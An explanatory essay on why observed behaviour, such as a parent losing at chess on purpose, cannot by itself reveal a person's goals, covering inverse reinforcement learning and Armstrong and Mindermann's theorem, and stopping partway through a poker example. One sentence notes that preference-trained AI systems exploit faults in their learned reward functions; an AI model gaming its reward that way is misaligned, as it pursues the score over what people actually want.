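# Losing on purpose: how context changes what human behaviour says about human goals

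## Two chess games and the question they raise

Parents sometimes lose games on purpose to small children, and teachers do the same with nervous beginners. This can look like bad play, since a person who wants to lose may make the same move as a person who wants to win but blunders. The resemblance matters to some artificial intelligence researchers because they hope to build machines that work out what people want by watching what they do, and such machines have to distinguish mistakes from deliberate choices.

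Stuart Armstrong, who worked on AI safety at the University of Oxford, illustrated the difficulty with two games of chess. In the first, Garry Kasparov, the world champion, plays in public in 1997 against IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, with $700,000 at stake. If Kasparov makes a weak move, the best explanation is that he made a mistake. In the second, Armstrong plays against his young daughter, below his strength so that she will enjoy the game. In some of their games he tried to lose, to give her confidence, while taking care not to make it too easy or too obvious. Sometimes he won anyway because he could not get her to see a trick he had left open to her.

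The failures to lose matter to the argument because a win is ordinarily good evidence that the winner wanted to win, and in Armstrong's games it wasn't. Someone who had only the score sheet would see a stronger player make a few poor moves and still win, which often happens when a strong player is trying to beat a weak one.

### Russell's objection and Armstrong's reply

The two games come from a dispute over a theoretical result. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argued that an observer cannot deduce the goals of a possibly irrational agent from its behaviour alone, because any goal fits the behaviour if the observer can assume the right kind of irrationality. The observer also needs a prior view of what counts as a goal and what counts as a mistake. They call such views normative assumptions, and hold that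 observation cannot supply them.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, questioned how much this mattered in practice. By Armstrong's account, Russell pointed to a game that Kasparov won against Deep Blue in 1997. He argued that it would be ridiculous to suppose Kasparov had been trying to lose and won by accident. If the theoretical result allows this reading but no sensible observer would consider it, the result may be true and still make little difference to people who build working systems.

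This form of the objection comes from Armstrong's report of it. Russell has made a related point in print about games that people lost. In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) discusses Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost to the program AlphaGo in 2016. Lee played one or more moves that guaranteed his defeat, and AlphaGo could detect this in at least some cases. Russell writes that it would still be wrong for AlphaGo to infer that Lee has "a preference for losing". The reasonable inference is that Lee preferred to win, but the limits of human calculation kept him from always finding the right move. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) applies the point to chess. The loser of a game made a mistake somewhere, and a machine that assumed perfect rationality "might well conclude that the human preferred to lose".

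These passages put Russell closer to Armstrong than the Kasparov objection suggests. In both, the machine needs to know how people think to avoid the false inference, and Russell says outright that it cannot assume the human is rational. He treats acquiring that knowledge as a serious research problem for AI, psychology and neuroscience. Armstrong and Mindermann would agree that the machine needs this knowledge, but they add that watching people for any length of time will not provide all of it, so somebody has to build part of it in. They and Russell therefore disagree far more about how much trouble this causes than about whether behaviour needs interpreting.

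Armstrong began his answer to the objection by agreeing that Kasparov obviously wanted to beat Deep Blue. But the evidence for this is the circumstances: a world champion was playing in public, against a new kind of opponent, for a great deal of money. Armstrong then imagined the same Kasparov playing in private against his own young daughter for 700,000 Monopoly dollars. Armstrong was fairly sure that Kasparov would not play his strongest chess in that game. Kasparov's skill and the number on the prize are the same in both games. The difference is the context, meaning the facts about a situation that are not in the moves, such as who the opponent is and what is at stake.

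Armstrong's further claim is that context does not come free. US dollars and Monopoly dollars are both coloured pieces of paper, and nothing in their physical make-up marks one kind as worth having. A critic might reply that a machine could learn the difference by watching people work for the first kind and leave the second in its box. Yet to conclude from this that people value US dollars is already to infer a goal from behaviour, so the critic has used the disputed step in order to defend it. (Armstrong went on to try out one possible source of such knowledge, the language model GPT-3.)

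The reply answers the objection as Armstrong reports it. Russell was right that the failed-loser story is absurd for Kasparov, but the same story was true of some games Armstrong played against his daughter, so the absurdity cannot lie in the story itself. The reply does not resolve all of Russell's doubt, however. If nearly every adult already has the assumptions needed to sort the two games correctly, a builder may find those assumptions easy enough to copy, and the theoretical result would be a smaller obstacle than it sounds.

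### The match of 1997

The match records support Armstrong's description, with one qualification about the money. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997), an account by two computer scientists, records six games between 3 and 11 May at the Equitable Center in Manhattan, for a prize fund of $1.1 million, of which the winner took $700,000. Deep Blue won by 3½ points to 2½. The Indian newspaper Business Standard reported that Kasparov received $400,000 for second place. Losing therefore cost him $300,000 in prize money, in addition to any harm to his standing as champion from losing to a computer in front of the world's press.

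Kasparov won only the first of the six games, so that must be the game Russell had in mind. It fits the ridiculous story better than one might expect. Kasparov gave up a rook for a lesser piece and a pawn because he wanted the kind of position that computers handled badly. According to Schaeffer and Plaat, later analysis found that Deep Blue could have drawn the game after the exchange of queens. An observer who didn't know the occasion could therefore say that the stronger player gave away material, the weaker one missed a way to escape, and the stronger player won. Nearly the same description would fit the game Armstrong tried to lose to his daughter but couldn't.

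The second game is stranger, because Kasparov resigned in a position he could have drawn by perpetual check, a series of checks that the opponent's king can never escape. Taken at face value, he chose no points over half a point. His team waited until lunch the next day to tell him about the draw. He thought in silence for five minutes, then conceded that he had missed it. Schaeffer and Plaat treat the resignation as an oversight, as did everyone else they mention, and Kasparov's reaction at lunch supports them. But that reaction came a day after the last move and is not part of the game.

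In the sixth and deciding game, Kasparov made a well-known opening blunder on his seventh move, and he resigned after nineteen. Observers disagreed about what he had intended. Some thought he had entered the line deliberately, with an answer prepared. Schaeffer and Plaat find this unlikely. They think he played two moves in the wrong order, and they cite the expression of horror on his face when he saw what he had done. According to Chessprogramming Wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997*, he knew the move could provoke a strong sacrifice and gambled that Deep Blue's opening book, its store of prepared moves, did not cover it. There is little evidence to show whether the move was a slip of memory or a bad gamble. In all these accounts Kasparov wanted to win, although his seventh move, taken alone, would fit a wish to lose.

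### Rewards, policies and planners

In the study of learning machines, a *reward function* describes what an agent wants by assigning a number to each state of affairs, or to each action in each state. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), a set of lecture notes from Stanford University, gives a chess player a reward of 1 for every winning position, −1 for every losing one and 0 for all the rest, because a player "typically prefers winning over losing". The word "typically" allows for exceptions such as Armstrong, whose rewards had the opposite signs on the evenings when he was trying to lose.

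A *policy* is a full description of what an agent does in every situation. A chess player's policy would be an enormous table listing a move for every possible position, including those that never arise. Anyone watching real games sees only a tiny fraction of that table.

Armstrong and Mindermann use the term *planner* for the process that turns a reward function (what a person wants) into a policy (what the person does). If R is the reward function, p the planner and π the policy, then p(R) = π. The planner includes all of a person's skill, as well as their haste, forgetfulness and bias. If Kasparov and a beginner both want to win, they share a reward function but have different planners. A *planner-reward pair* is one possible explanation of a piece of behaviour. At least two pairs could explain a single weak move. The player may want to win but plan imperfectly, or want to lose and plan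 well. Armstrong's failed attempts to lose require a third pair, in which the player wants to lose but isn't good enough at it.

In reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward function and the machine searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. *Inverse reinforcement learning*, or IRL, starts from observed behaviour and infers a reward function that would account for it. Russell, who raised the doubts about Armstrong's result on IRL, introduced the method in a 1998 paper and published the first algorithms for it with Andrew Ng in 2000.

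An IRL system cannot run the inference without some assumption about the planner. The simplest is that people always choose the best action for their goals, and it leads straight to the mistake about Lee Sedol. The usual repair is *Boltzmann rationality*, which Armstrong and Mindermann also call noisy rationality. It lets people err, and makes better actions exponentially more likely than worse ones:

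P(a) ∝ exp(β Q(a))

Here P(a) is the probability that the person takes action a, and Q(a) is how good that action is by the person's own reward function, including expected later rewards. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing exp(β Q) for each available action by the total for all of them gives probabilities that add up to one. β (beta) measures how reliably the person picks the better action. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the person becomes almost certain to take the best action. Russell writes in a note to his book that the probability of an error shrinks exponentially as the size of the error increases.

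Suppose a player who wants to win is choosing between two moves, and leave draws aside. After the strong move the player wins 80 per cent of the time, so on Van Roy's scale the move is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. After the weak move the player wins half the time, so it is worth 0. With β = 5, the strong move gets a weight of exp(3), about 20.1, and the weak move gets a weight of exp(0) = 1. The player therefore chooses the strong move about 95 per cent of the time and blunders the other 5 per cent. A less reliable player, with β = 1, blunders about 35 per cent of the time.

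If the player wants to lose instead, the strong move is worth −0.6 and the weak one is still worth 0, so with β = 5 the player picks the weak move 95 per cent of the time. On this model, a weak move is about twenty times as probable from someone who wants to lose as from someone who wants to win. The ratio grows with skill, and at β = 10, which suits a champion better, it is about 400 to 1. If an observer had only the formula, a blunder by Kasparov would be far stronger evidence of a wish to lose than the same blunder by an ordinary parent. Almost everybody believes the reverse, so whatever outweighs those odds for Kasparov has to come from outside the formula.

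### Why it matters for machines

Misjudging someone's intentions matters more for a machine that acts on its judgement than for a chess spectator, who does no harm by misreading a player. Russell argues that the standard way of building AI, in which people fix an objective and the machine pursues it, fails outside artificial settings such as board games, because people cannot write down everything they care about completely and correctly. He proposes machines that pursue human objectives while remaining uncertain what those are, and that treat human behaviour, including commands, requests, choices and even inaction, as evidence of them. How well such a machine serves people therefore depends on how well it interprets their behaviour.

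A system that only imitated Armstrong wouldn't need to infer his goals, but if it copied his moves from games with his daughter, it would play badly against everybody. Armstrong and Mindermann note that designers often prefer to learn a reward function when they want the machine to outperform the person or cope with new surroundings. The machine then has to separate what the person wanted from the person's mistakes. For example, an assistant that suggests chess moves would help Kasparov lose faster if it treated his blunder as intentional, and would show Armstrong how to beat his daughter if it treated his generosity as a blunder.

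More data does not always correct such an error. Russell gives the example of a robot, Robbie, that is trying to learn how much a woman called Harriet values paperclips. Robbie starts out certain that a paperclip is worth at least 25 cents to her. It offers her four paperclips for one staple, and she refuses. Under Robbie's assumption, the refusal must be a mistake. Because small mistakes are more likely than large ones, Robbie's best guess is the lowest value it allows, 25 cents. With each further refusal, Robbie grows more certain of this wrong figure. If Harriet values paperclips at less than 25 cents, her refusals are sensible, but Robbie treats every one as a mistake. Robbie takes a choice for an error, which is the reverse of the Lee Sedol mistake. A machine would make the same mistake as Robbie if it watched Armstrong lose to his daughter and concluded that he was bad at chess.

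Developers already use close relatives of this formula. Van Roy describes a common method in which people pick which of two stretches of behaviour they prefer, and a program fits a reward function to their choices. The method rests on the logit choice model, which is Boltzmann rationality for two options. He writes that such choice data have played an important role in guiding modern AI products, though the systems remain prone to exploit faults in the reward functions they have learned. People who answer these comparisons are seldom losing on purpose, so the chess cases do not apply directly. But the model treats every choice of the lower-scoring option as noise, even when the person had a reason that the scores leave out.

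Kasparov and Armstrong might each make the same weak move in the same position. Most people would call Kasparov's move an error and Armstrong's a kindness, and they would very probably be right about both. What, besides the moves, justifies them in treating one game as a mistake and the other as deliberate?

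## What it is to lose on purpose

A *deliberate loss* is a game that someone loses, or plays to lose, because losing is their aim. The definition includes the games that Armstrong meant to lose to his daughter but won by accident. It excludes games that a player only expects to lose, such as a beginner's game against a grandmaster. It also excludes most resignations. Kasparov chose to lose when he resigned the second game against Deep Blue, but only because he believed he had already lost.

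In *Games* (2020), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen separates two things a player may want. The *in-game goal* is the result the player aims at during the game, such as checkmate. The *purpose of playing* is the reason for playing at all, such as prize money, exercise or an evening with friends. In a party game, the goal is to win and the purpose is usually to have fun. Someone who plays charades so fiercely that everyone else is miserable may win without achieving that purpose.

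The same can happen with a deliberate loss. A chess-playing parent writes in the magazine Guernica that their preteen son quit the game soon after the parent stopped letting him win. Each deliberate loss achieved the parent's in-game goal, which was to lose, whatever its effect on the boy's interest in chess. A loss is deliberate if the player's in-game goal is to lose, and the purpose behind that goal can be almost anything. Armstrong wanted to give his daughter confidence, and a match-fixer wants money.

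### Weak moves with other explanations

At least five other kinds of play can produce the same weak move.

| Kind of play | In-game goal | Typical purpose of playing | Why the move is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunder | To win | Any, including a prize | The player overlooked something |
| Low effort | To win, if it takes little trouble | Company, or passing the time | The player did not look hard |
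| Accepted handicap | To win in spite of the handicap | A close contest with a weaker player | The player has given up stronger options |
| Trying out an opening | To win with the new opening | Learning what the opening is worth | The opening is unfamiliar or unsound |
| Playing for a lively game | To win, while the game lasts | The excitement of the struggle | The player prefers complications to safety |
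| Deliberate loss | To lose | A child's confidence | The player wants a weak move |

Suppose a friend whispers a winning move to each of these players, and none of them minds taking advice. The deliberate loser would ignore it. The player who was about to blunder would take it gladly, and so would the lazy one, since the friend has done the work. The player with a handicap would take it if the handicap allowed, and the one trying out an opening would take it once the opening was over.

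A player can try to win without caring much about the result, so low effort is not the same as indifference, though it can look like it. Schmidt, Hardecker and Tomasello (2016) say in *Preschoolers understand the normativity of cooperatively structured competition* that in competitive games generally, players have to aim at winning for there to be a contest, but they need not be disappointed when they lose.

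A handicap may be open, as when the stronger chess player starts without a queen, or private. In *The opacity of play*, Nguyen (2021) writes that when a newcomer to a board game makes a ruinous error in the first few moves, he usually ignores it, because exploiting it would gain him a small advantage and leave the newcomer with a miserable evening. If another player is struggling later in the game, he may stop taking advantage of their position but otherwise keep playing hard. He is still trying to win, under a restriction he has set himself, though an onlooker could think he was letting the other player win.

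Even the best players experiment routinely. The computer scientist Epstein (2022) writes in *Playing for More than the Win* that a chess grandmaster typically keeps about a dozen well-practised openings and replaces a few each year. A player who tries a new opening in a casual game may accept a lower chance of winning that game to improve their chances in later ones.

The player who wants a lively game is the hardest to classify, because they may turn down a win. In *Games and the Art of Agency*, Nguyen (2019) describes a ten-year-old boy who was beating his father at Monopoly. Whenever his father was about to go bankrupt, the boy offered him free cash so he could enjoy bankrupting him again. The boy repeatedly put off winning, but he never wanted to lose. His in-game goal had become something like staying ahead for as long as possible.

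### The player who does not try

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defended his definition of game-playing, which bears directly on deliberate loss. The short form of the definition is that playing a game is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

Suits had set out the parts of the definition five years earlier, in *The Elements of Sport* (1973). Every game has a goal that one can describe without mentioning the game. He calls it the *pre-lusory* goal, from the Latin *ludus*, a game. In a race it is being across the finish line ahead of the others, and in golf it is having the ball in the hole. In chess it would be an arrangement of pieces in which the opponent's king is under attack and cannot escape.

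The rules then forbid the easiest ways of reaching that goal. A runner may not cut across the infield, and a chess player may not pick up the pieces and set them down in a checkmate. Winning means reaching the goal by permitted means. Finally, the player needs what Suits calls the *lusory attitude*, which means accepting the rules just so that the activity they make possible can take place. Outside games, people accept a restriction because breaking it would do some harm. The infield isn't dangerous, but runners stay on the track because otherwise there would be no race.

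Suits notes that a runner could truthfully give three purposes for entering a race: to take part, to win, or to cross the line first. He says that taking part is, strictly speaking, a goal people have in life, like wealth or glory, rather than a goal within the game, so it belongs with the purposes of playing.

He also distinguishes *constitutive* rules, which make a game what it is, from *rules of skill*, such as keeping your eye on the ball. Someone who breaks a rule of skill is still playing the game, but badly, whereas someone who breaks a constitutive rule is not playing it. Kasparov's seventh move in the last game of the 1997 match broke a rule of skill, so on this account he was playing chess badly.

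In *The Grasshopper*, Suits calls a person who keeps the rules without pursuing the goal a *trifler*. The Marginalian's essay on the book, *The Grasshopper, the Game of Life, and the “Lusory Attitude”* (2026), lists two other characters who can ruin a game. Cheats recognise the goal but not the rules, and spoilsports recognise neither.

Schmidt and colleagues apply the idea to chess. A trifler could make only legal moves while intending to lose. They deny that this is competitive play, because people who enter a competitive game assume that both sides will try to win. In a competitive game, the players agree to want opposite results. When a parent tries to lose, parent and child want the same result, and usually only the parent knows it, though young children sometimes object when they notice.

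Armstrong was a trifler in this sense on the evenings when he tried to lose. The word misleadingly suggests idleness here, since losing convincingly to a child may take more thought than winning.

### Trying to win for the sake of the struggle

Suits's definition requires players to try to reach the goal, but it doesn't specify why they care about reaching it. Nguyen adds a distinction between two kinds of reason. In *achievement play*, a person plays in order to win, either for its own sake or for something that follows from winning, such as money. Kasparov had strong reasons to play this way against Deep Blue. In *striving play*, a person temporarily takes up the aim of winning because the struggle is worth having. The player adopts the end for the sake of the means, which Nguyen describes as the reverse of what people usually do in ordinary life. A person can do both at once, for instance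 by playing poker for both the money and the enjoyment of the contest.

Nguyen's evidence that striving play exists comes partly from choices people make outside the game. He took up racquetball with his spouse for health and enjoyment. He imagines that they are evenly matched and that a professional offers free lessons to him alone. An achievement player should accept. Nguyen thinks he could quite reasonably refuse, because he would start to win too often and the games would stop being fun. Yet he can enjoy the games only if he tries wholeheartedly to win each one. He would be giving up future wins by refusing the lessons, but he would not lose any game deliberately.

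He also describes what he calls stupid games, which are fun only if the players try to win and are funniest when they fail. In Twister, the players try to keep their balance, and the best moment comes when they all fall over each other. They hope to collapse, but anyone who does so on purpose spoils the fun. People can therefore play a game because they want to fail, while still trying to succeed as they play.

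Nguyen's achievement players and striving players both try to win while the game lasts, so someone who loses on purpose is neither. A parent who loses on purpose is closer to the achievement player, because the result itself matters to the parent. Armstrong valued the loss for what would follow from it, as a professional values a win for the prize.

People's reasons for playing a game sometimes affect how they play, even when the goal within the game stays the same. Nguyen discusses an example from another philosopher, Adrian Currie, in which friends at a party are playing a silly game and a rich guest offers a collection of Fabergé eggs to the winner of the next round. The friends were already trying to win, but now they play in earnest and the game stops being fun. In serious tournaments, by contrast, Nguyen thinks that people who love the struggle and people who love victory play equally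 hard. The difference between them may appear only when an athlete who is still winning quits because the sport is no longer enjoyable.

### Three hard cases

Armstrong wanted his daughter to win by seeing a trick for herself. One could describe this as two goals, that he lose and that she see the trick, or as a single conditional goal, to lose only if she sees it. If she kept missing the trick and he gave away pieces until she could hardly help winning, he would half succeed under the first description and fail under the second. His account fits the conditional goal better, because he sometimes won games that he could presumably have lost by giving away more.

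In Suits's model for a goal of this kind, a man called Jones wants to get from A to C without going through B, and before a rival does. He has no particular interest in being at C, so a lift through B would be useless to him. In the same way, a parent may have no interest in losing if the child did nothing to earn the win.

The condition changes which moves are good. Suppose the parent has three moves to choose from, and the numbers are as follows:

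- After the strongest move, the daughter wins 5 games in 100, all by her own efforts.
- If the parent leaves a trick open, she finds it and wins 40 games in 100.
- If the parent gives away the queen, she wins 90 games in 100 but knows that the win was a present.

A parent who wants to win against their daughter should play the strongest move, and one who wants only to lose should give away the queen. A parent who wants her to earn the win should leave the trick open, because she then earns a win in 40 games out of 100. She earns 5 if the parent plays the strongest move and none if the parent gives away the queen.

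A move is therefore *suboptimal* only relative to a goal. Leaving the trick open is a poor chess move but an excellent way to encourage the child, while giving away the queen is poor for both purposes. So a parent can't find the most encouraging move by reversing the ranking of good chess moves, because that would put giving away the queen first. Epstein similarly observes that expert play in a version of tic-tac-toe where players must avoid getting three in a row doesn't obviously resemble expert play in the ordinary game.

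The parent who tries to lose but wins is easier to describe, because we need only one goal, which the parent failed to achieve. Suits likewise allows that a runner can take full part in a race and fail to finish first. Failing to lose is especially easy when the loss is supposed to depend on the child. Some parents may also hate losing and hold back from it at the last moment. They would have two conflicting goals, but we can't infer this from the win alone.

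In the remaining case, a parent starts a game intending to lose but becomes absorbed in winning. The parent plays gently for fifteen moves, then notices an attractive attack and goes through with it, so the in-game goal has changed. The purpose of playing may still be to build the child's confidence, although the parent is no longer acting on it. Averaging the parent's goal over the whole game would suggest a mild preference for losing, which the parent never had at any point.

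Nguyen's work helps explain how this happens. He calls in-game goals *disposable ends* because people can adopt and drop them quickly without disturbing what they care about in the rest of life. He argues that a player often has to put the reason for playing out of mind to enjoy the struggle fully. Camp, discussing his account, describes striving play's "motivational two-step", in which the player adopts a goal and then turns away from the reason for adopting it. A parent who is used to playing chess seriously may do this without deciding to.

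A player who has become absorbed in winning can also change back. Nguyen describes a *flickering* player, who is absorbed in winning most of the time but occasionally looks up to see how the others are getting on. The player may do this while someone else takes a turn, or on noticing that somebody is unhappy, and then adjusts and goes back to the game. A parent who looks up from the attack, sees the child's face and starts to lose again has changed goals twice. Players don't always become absorbed, though. Nguyen says that when he teaches a game to complete novices, he usually keeps the larger purpose in view throughout.

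### Is the parent still playing chess?

Under Suits's definition, playing a game means trying to reach its goal, so a parent who is trying to be checkmated is not playing chess. The parent is trifling, even if every move is legal and the child is playing. Kasparov was therefore playing chess when he blundered, but Armstrong was not when he tried to lose.

By Suits's standards, losing to a child on purpose is closer to work than to play, unless the parent comes to enjoy the challenge of losing well for its own sake. It resembles a game in which the aim is to lose, because the parent accepts restrictions that rule out the quickest ways to lose, such as making only legal moves and not resigning or giving away pieces too obviously. But Suits's definition requires players to accept unnecessary obstacles just so that the activity can take place. The parent has a further reason, which makes the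 obstacles necessary: a win that came too easily would do nothing for the child's confidence. Suits contrasts games with cases in which people avoid an efficient method because of its other consequences, as when nations at war refrain from using nuclear weapons, and the parent's restraint is such a case.

Many people would find this too strict. The parent took turns, kept to the rules and accepted the result, and people would ordinarily call that playing chess. Nguyen agrees with critics that Suits's definition does not cover every kind of game-playing, since make-believe and some storytelling games involve no real struggle against obstacles. He keeps the definition as a description of one important kind of play. If he is right, a parent can fall outside the definition and still be playing, much as a coach can play against a pupil mainly to improve the pupil's game.

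In *Chess is Not a Game*, Vossen (2008) draws on Suits to distinguish a game from the idea of a game, and concludes that chess is not a game. A milder use of her distinction would let both sides keep part of their position. Parent and child share the idea of chess, including the board, the rules and what counts as checkmate, but only the child is playing a game in Suits's sense.

The ordinary sense of "playing" seems to describe what happened at the table better, but Suits is right that something is missing from the contest. Either way, an observer gains little from being told that Armstrong was playing chess. In Suits's sense, he was playing only if he was trying to win, so nobody could know he was playing without first knowing his goal. In the ordinary sense, he was playing even on the evenings when he was trying to lose, so the observer still wouldn't know his goal.

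## Why the moves alone cannot show what a player wants

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a parent's moves in a game can never show by themselves whether the parent is trying to lose, even to an observer who knows what the parent would do in every possible position. The proof takes only two sentences, but it is harder to say how much follows from it.

### Four explanations of one move

Suppose a chess player has two legal moves. One gives checkmate at once, and the other lets the opponent give checkmate. The player makes the losing move.

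To explain the choice, the observer needs a planner-reward pair, and at least four pairs lead to the losing move.

| Player | Reward for the mating move | Reward for the losing move | How the player chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent, wants to lose | −1 | 1 | Takes the move with the highest reward |
| Perverse, wants to win | 1 | −1 | Takes the move with the lowest reward |
| Moves by habit, wants nothing | 0 | 0 | Makes this move whatever the rewards are |
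| Fallible, wants to win | 1 | −1 | Usually takes the best move, but overlooks this one |

The losing move fits all four explanations equally well. Most people watching a championship match would choose the fallible player and never consider the others. The competent loser seems far-fetched in a championship, but it is an everyday explanation in games like Armstrong's with his daughter, where a parent sees the mate and doesn't play it so that the child can win.

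The perverse player, a much stranger case, understands the position perfectly and wants to win, yet reliably picks the move that does most to prevent a win. The player who moves by habit has no aim and would make the same move even if the rewards were different.

### The theorem and its proof

Armstrong and Mindermann call a pair of a planner and a reward function *compatible* with a policy if the planner, applied to the reward function, produces exactly that policy. The more important half of their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof takes p to be the planner that turns every reward function, including R, into π.

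The other half starts from the planner. If a planner can produce a certain policy, then by definition some reward function makes it do so. Armstrong and Mindermann call both proofs trivial.

The planner in the proof works like the player who moves by habit, but in every position rather than just one. It ignores the reward function, so the observer can pair it with any goal. The observer can claim that the player wants to win, to lose, or to finish the game with both bishops still on the board, and no move will contradict the claim.

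More observation does not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the whole policy and can predict every action perfectly. Their framework also lets the description of a situation include everything that led up to it, so Kasparov's policy would cover both his match against Deep Blue and the imaginary game against his daughter.

Suppose an observer with this policy finds that Kasparov plays his best against the computer and holds back against his daughter. He may want to beat the computer and please his daughter, and act sensibly to do both. Or he may want to lose to the computer and upset his daughter, but always do the opposite of what would achieve his aims. Both explanations predict every move correctly. So an observer can know everything about the context and still need to know how context relates to what people want.

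The same applies when a friend whispers a winning move. A deliberate loser would ignore the advice, but so would a perverse player who wanted to win. Ignoring it therefore doesn't show which goal the player has.

Specialists in IRL already knew of two other, less serious reasons why a reward function can be hard to identify. First, a player who values a win at 10 and a loss at −10 has the same preferences and makes the same choices as one who values them at 1 and −1, so nobody needs to tell the two scales apart. Second, a player who captures a queen on the way to winning might have wanted the win or the queen. If the player is rational, a position in which those aims conflict will show which one the player wanted more. If the player may be irrational, new positions need not help, because each new choice may be another mistake.

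### What a wrong guess can cost

Suppose a machine chooses one of the two moves for the player. Its *regret* is the best result available minus the result it gets, both measured by the player's true reward function. If the machine gives checkmate when the player wanted to lose, the result is −1 when it could have been 1, so the regret is 2, the largest possible here. The regret is the same if the machine makes the losing move for a player who wanted to win.

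If the machine tossed a coin, the average result would be 0 whichever aim the player had, and the regret would be 1. That is half the worst-case regret, and no other way of choosing guarantees a lower one.

Tom Everitt and colleagues proved a general version of this in 2017, which Armstrong and Mindermann apply to human goals. For any policy a machine follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function. Every reward function is compatible with the person's behaviour, so the machine cannot rule out that one by observing the person.

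This is a worst-case bound. It does not imply that a machine that learned from people's behaviour would usually do so badly, because it does not establish how likely the damaging reward function is.

### Why the simplest explanation does not help

The theorem is one of the "no free lunch" results, which show that no method of learning works without assumptions about the problem. Scientists usually prefer the simplest theory that fits the facts, a habit known as Occam's razor, and this preference is often enough of an assumption to make learning possible. One might expect it to work here too, since "he wanted to win and made a mistake" sounds simpler than a story about a perverse grandmaster.

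Armstrong and Mindermann mainly claim that choosing the simplest explanation of a player's moves does not show what the player wants. They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a full description of a thing.

The argument begins with the fact that no compatible pair of planner and reward function can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. This is because applying the planner to the reward function produces the policy, and this takes only a short extra instruction.

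They then show how to build three compatible pairs from the policy at almost no cost:

- The *indifferent* pair has a planner that runs the policy whatever the reward, and a reward function that is zero everywhere.
- The *greedy* pair has a reward function that gives 1 to whatever action the policy takes and 0 to any other, and a planner that takes the highest immediate reward.
- The *anti-greedy* pair gives −1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to anything else, and its planner takes the lowest immediate reward.

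As an invented example, suppose the shortest program for a player's policy is a million characters long, and the instruction to apply a planner to a reward function takes 20. Any compatible pair must then be at least 999,980 characters long. If turning the policy into the indifferent pair takes another 30 characters, that pair is at most 1,000,030 characters long, so it is at most 50 characters longer than the shortest compatible pair.

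Armstrong and Mindermann call these pairs *degenerate*, and they are useless for finding out what anybody wants. Under the greedy pair, Kasparov wanted to do everything he ever did, including blunder on the seventh move of the last game. The pair gives him a separate wish for each move, but no overall aim of losing. A player who was competently trying to lose would look for another way to do it if the opponent missed the first.

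#### Reversing the goal

Any pair has a mirror image, in which the goal is the opposite and the planner is reversed to match. Armstrong and Mindermann define the reversed planner −p as the one that treats a reward function R as p would treat −R. Applying it to the opposite goal gives

−p(−R) = p(R) = π

because the two minus signs cancel. Adding them to a program takes very little space, so whichever pair is the true one, a pair with exactly the opposite goal is about as simple. For the game that Kasparov won against Deep Blue, the mirror image is a Kasparov who wanted to lose and chose his moves by a method that worked against him. It is a more thorough version of the story that Russell found ridiculous.

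One of the two may still be a few characters shorter, but that difference would depend on the programming language and would not be evidence about Kasparov.

#### The choice of language

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, and Armstrong and Mindermann concede that their result is false in some languages. Somebody could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the true planner and reward function, while every other pair requires an enormous program. The razor would then give the right answer, but only because the designer already knew it and built it into the language.

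Translating a program from one language to another adds at most a fixed number of characters, but there is no limit to how large that number can be for different pairs of languages. The result therefore applies only to "reasonable" languages, where the operations it relies on, such as putting a minus sign in front of a reward function, take only short programs. Ordinary programming languages seem to qualify, but how to define a reasonable language in general is an old, unsolved problem.

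The razor also fails under other measures of simplicity. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider counting a program's running time as well as its length. The indifferent pair still counts as simple, because it runs the policy only once. The greedy pair is slower, because its planner must run the policy once for every available move, perhaps thirty times in a typical chess position, but Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a way to speed it up.

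They also discuss a rule that the planner and the reward function must be about equally complex. The three degenerate pairs would break this rule, since each puts nearly all its complexity in one part. But one could use the indifferent pair in half of all situations and the greedy pair in the other half to divide the complexity in any proportion.

#### How complex is the right answer?

The argument so far shows that the simplest explanations include useless ones. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the reasonable explanation, the one that matches human judgement about what people want and where they go wrong, is not among the simplest. If so, a machine that followed Occam's razor would favour other explanations over it.

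One reason is the amount of detail in human error. In a well-known experiment on *anchoring*, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of a shopper's planner would have to specify how strong that effect is for each person and product, since it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs need no such detail because, on the greedy pair for instance, nobody ever makes a mistake.

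Another reason the moves alone cannot show what a player wants is that people disagree about what counts as a mistake. A 1984 comparison found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In 1974, Slovic and Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational choice in a famous puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The order of questions can also affect how people describe their own values. An observer who knew what a parent would do in every situation still could not tell from that alone whether letting a child win at chess was a kindness or a misguided way to teach the game.

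Finally, philosophers and economists have long searched for a simple way to infer goals from behaviour and have not found one. The authors treat this as a hint, not a proof, and call the whole claim a conjecture.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that the reasonable pair is more complex than the policy it produces. Human behaviour is extremely complicated, so the reasonable pair could be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate it. If people choose by pursuing goals with a flawed planner, the shortest program for their behaviour might contain that planner and those goals. The best answer offered is that the reasonable pair also determines how far every choice falls short of the person's goals. If there is no short way to compute this from the policy, the pair must contain additional information. Nobody has found a short way, but that does not prove there isn't one.

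The reversal does not depend on the conjecture. Even if the reasonable pair were the simplest of all, its mirror image would be nearly as simple, so an observer who favours simpler explanations would have little reason to conclude that Kasparov wanted to win rather than lose.

A machine that is meant to help somebody has to identify which part of an explanation of their behaviour is the goal, and compatible pairs differ on this. Prediction does not require identifying the goal, because all compatible pairs predict a person's behaviour equally well. A sceptic may suspect that the argument proves too much, since a physicist could also describe the universe with an empty starting state and a law that lists everything that will ever happen. But a physicist who wants only to predict events can use any theory that gives the right predictions.

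### Alice's call

Perverse planners are hard to take seriously, so Armstrong and Mindermann add a poker example with sane players. Alice and Bob are playing Texas hold 'em, in which each player combines two private cards with five shared ones. The shared cards are a seven, two tens, a queen and a king. Alice holds two more kings, which gives her a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens, which would give him four of a kind.

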